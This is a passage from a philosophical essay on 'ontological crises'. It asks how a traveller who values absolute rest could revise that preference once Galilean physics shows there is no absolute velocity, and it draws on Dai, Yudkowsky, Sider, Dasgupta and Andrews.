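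Measuring from the station and measuring from the Sun are versions of one response, and they require different actions.

### Becoming indifferent

Under boosts, all her possible velocities form one orbit, so the quotient of the line of velocities is a single point. A utility on that point can't rank one velocity above another. Averaging a utility over orbits removes its variation within them, and this is an extreme case because there is only one orbit.

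If the traveller's utility is −v² plus a term for her friends' happiness, the second term remains, so the loss may be small. The size of the change depends on how much absolute rest mattered to her. In a comment on Wei Dai's *ontological crisis in humans* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader considers people who rank avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. Their lesser concerns have almost no influence on what they do, because even a tiny chance of divine displeasure outweighs them. If these people stop believing in God, the lesser concerns suddenly determine everything they do. A traveller who had put absolute rest above all else would face a similar upheaval.

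Dai raises the possibility that indifference could spread much further. He imagines a robot built to collect spare change around a house, with a utility function that refers to objects with shapes and colours. A prankster replaces its model of the world with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives the kind of input it was written for. Dai suggests that human values have a similar form. We think of a person's pain as a label attached to that person, but physics contains no such labels. People mostly avoid the robot's problem by keeping their everyday model and consulting physics for particular purposes. Dai asks whether there may be no principled way to translate our values into a model based on physics, which would make nihilism the right conclusion.

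He borrows the term "ontological crisis" from de Blanc, whose method translates a utility function from one model to another by matching their states. Matching by structure alone would not help the traveller, because a Galilean model gives no reason to translate its states into one absolute velocity rather than another.

### Measuring from something else

Yudkowsky is less worried than Dai. He imagines that people value warmth for its own sake, then discover that heat is disordered kinetic energy. They could despair because the world contains only moving particles, or they could conclude that warmth was real all along and that they now know what it is made of. He recommends the second reaction as a default. When X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. He calls this *rescuing the utility function*.

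The rescue works for heat because temperature is a function of the new description. We can calculate which summers are warm from how the particles move, so people who preferred warm summers can still prefer them. Absolute velocity is not a function of anything in Galilean spacetime, so no Y takes its place. According to another comment on Dai's essay, it seems far harder in general to deal with a part of one's ontology that turns out not to be real than with one that is merely not fundamental.

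Dai thinks that losing one's belief in God is a fairly mild ontological change, because a world without gods is a special case of a world with gods, in which their number is zero. A utility function that refers to gods can still be evaluated there. The traveller's utility function, however, depends on absolute velocity. The new theory assigns no value to that quantity, not even zero, so the function can't be evaluated.

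To keep a version of her wish, she has to choose a substitute for absolute rest. The closest may be rest relative to the cosmic background radiation, the state of motion in which the radiation looks almost the same in every direction. The solar system moves at about 370 km/s relative to that state, so she would need a much longer burn to reach it than to stop relative to the Sun. The radiation fills the visible universe, as absolute space was supposed to, but rest relative to it is still not absolute rest.

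The choice of substitute resembles an example that Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, takes from Karen Bennett. Some bars call any cocktail in a V-shaped glass a martini, even one made with green apple liqueur, and purists object. Sider thinks there may be a correct answer about what "martini" means in English, but that whether such a drink is a martini still isn't an objective question, because we could easily have used the word more narrowly without changing its basic role. He proposes to test whether a sentence is objective by asking whether its truth value would change if its words had other meanings that could play the same role. By this test, "I am at rest" isn't objective if "rest" could equally mean rest relative to the station or to the Sun, but "I am at rest relative to the station" seems to pass. If the traveller adopts the second sentence as her goal, she has a perfectly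 good utility function, but she has to defend the choice of the station as part of her values.

### Treating the wish as confused

Yudkowsky's article also describes a case in which we shouldn't look for the closest substitute. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory on its value. When they learn that the fluid doesn't exist, they could transfer their concern to whatever resembles it most, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it is more appealing to return to the feelings about warmth they had before adopting the theory, and connect them to the world as it is. He gives the same advice to someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God.

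Absolute space seems more like caloric than like heat, since it belongs to a theory that people adopted to explain their experience of motion. If the traveller recalls what she wanted before she learned the theory, she may find that she likes a ride without jolts and a view that doesn't slide past the window. The first depends on acceleration and the second on relative motion, so boosting everything by the same velocity changes neither. She could have had both by turning the engine off and staying beside the station, whereas the burn would have given her neither.

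Sophistication supports this diagnosis. She can still write down velocities, but models related by a boost are treated as isomorphic. "I am at absolute rest" is then true in one model and false in an isomorphic one, like "there are exactly two right gloves" in a theory that no longer specifies which kind is right-handed. The sentence therefore doesn't pick out a set of situations she could want. A traveller who thinks her wish was confused hasn't ranked the velocities yet, because she first has to find out what the wish was about, whereas an indifferent traveller has considered them all and ranked them equally.

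A useful test, suggested by Yudkowsky, is to ask what we would have valued if we had always known the facts and nobody had told us to be upset about them. A child taught from the start to think in terms of Galilean spacetime would probably learn to want stillness relative to some object, and would find the traveller's wish hard to understand.

The test doesn't prove that she should change. Yudkowsky admits that an agent that has erased its feelings about warmth is as consistent as one that values disordered kinetic energy, and that neither would want to become the other. Only an agent that is still confused has a reason to listen to the arguments. Coherence alone doesn't tell that agent which values to settle on, because it could coherently measure from the Sun, measure from the station or be indifferent.

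Going back is also risky. Yudkowsky points out that people may have reached some of their best moral beliefs partly through factual mistakes. Christian theology, for instance, helped bring about opposition to slavery. Someone who discarded every value with a false belief in its history could lose some they would be right to keep. Valuing absolute rest seems safe to give up, but mainly because it is hard to say what else would be lost with it.

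### Keeping absolute rest as real

The remaining response is that absolute space exists and that it matters whether one is at rest in it. This treats only the Newtonian symmetries as redundant, so −v² is invariant and needs no repair. Like the belief in one true gauge, it takes one of the frames related by boosts to be correct.

Even if absolute space exists, it doesn't follow that anyone should care about it. *Realism and the Absence of Value*, by Dasgupta, makes a related point against philosophers who believe that the world has an objective structure. As Andrews (2023) recounts the argument in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, these realists say that good theories should use "natural" properties, such as green, because those properties match the world's structure. Theories should avoid properties such as grue, which applies to things that are green if observed before a certain date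 and blue otherwise. Dasgupta asks why matching this structure is valuable. Someone else could posit a different structure that grue matches and claim the same value for matching that. Calling one set of properties natural doesn't explain why we should prefer it.

Dasgupta is discussing what theories should aim for, but a similar question arises for the traveller. Suppose Newton was right about absolute space, and let "glide" mean moving at an absolute velocity of exactly 30 km/s. Absolute space then explains how rest differs from gliding, but not why she should want one rather than the other. She can't reply that rest is special because its velocity is zero, since that only describes the structure again.

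The traveller can use a reply from Andrews, who proposes that realists accept some value as primitive, meaning that nothing further explains it. If a thing has value in itself, an explanation that appealed to anything else would be mistaken, which is why there is none. Andrews also turns the demand for explanation against Dasgupta, who holds that natural properties are just the ones we prefer. One can ask why it matters what we prefer, and then why it matters whether a value has an explanation. She can add that justifications for friendship or happiness also run out eventually.

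Sider considers another answer, inspired by Jonathan Schaffer, that bringing in grue-like alternatives changes the subject. On this view, she asked whether to be at rest, so facts about gliding are irrelevant. Sider thinks that anyone who replies to Dasgupta will eventually have to say something like this. But he thinks it is premature if it rests only on the meaning of "should", because other people could give the word a different meaning and reach the opposite conclusion in the same way.

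The traveller may not need any of these answers. Dasgupta challenges people who say that a value is objective, and he is content to explain value by human preferences. If she says only that she wants to be at absolute rest, not that everyone ought to, her preference is already the kind of explanation he accepts. Expected utility theory doesn't restrict what she may want either. If someone objects that she acts on a prior that no evidence supports, she can reply that people often have to act on beliefs they can't test.

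This defence is fairly successful. She is consistent if she really believes in absolute space. But her position is still stranger than refusing the experience machine. A person who hopes that unreachable people are happy can reason from people they have met. Nobody has ever observed an absolute velocity, so her prior has no basis except the theory or her own inclination.

Her wish for absolute rest also doesn't depend on whether she is at rest. If we boosted the whole universe, she would have the same thoughts, learn the same physics and want rest just as much. Absolute rest can't have pleased her in the past or led her to anything else she values, whereas people's concern about betrayal comes partly from knowing loyal and disloyal people. We therefore lack the most common reason for trusting an unusual preference, that the person may have noticed something good that the rest of us have missed.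 This doesn't show that her wish is irrational, since the origin of a wish doesn't settle whether it is worth having.

She will also have trouble getting help. She could ask the second traveller, who wants absolute rest just as much as she does, to take over the controls while she sleeps. But the second traveller would leave the engine off, because her own prior has a mean of 0.
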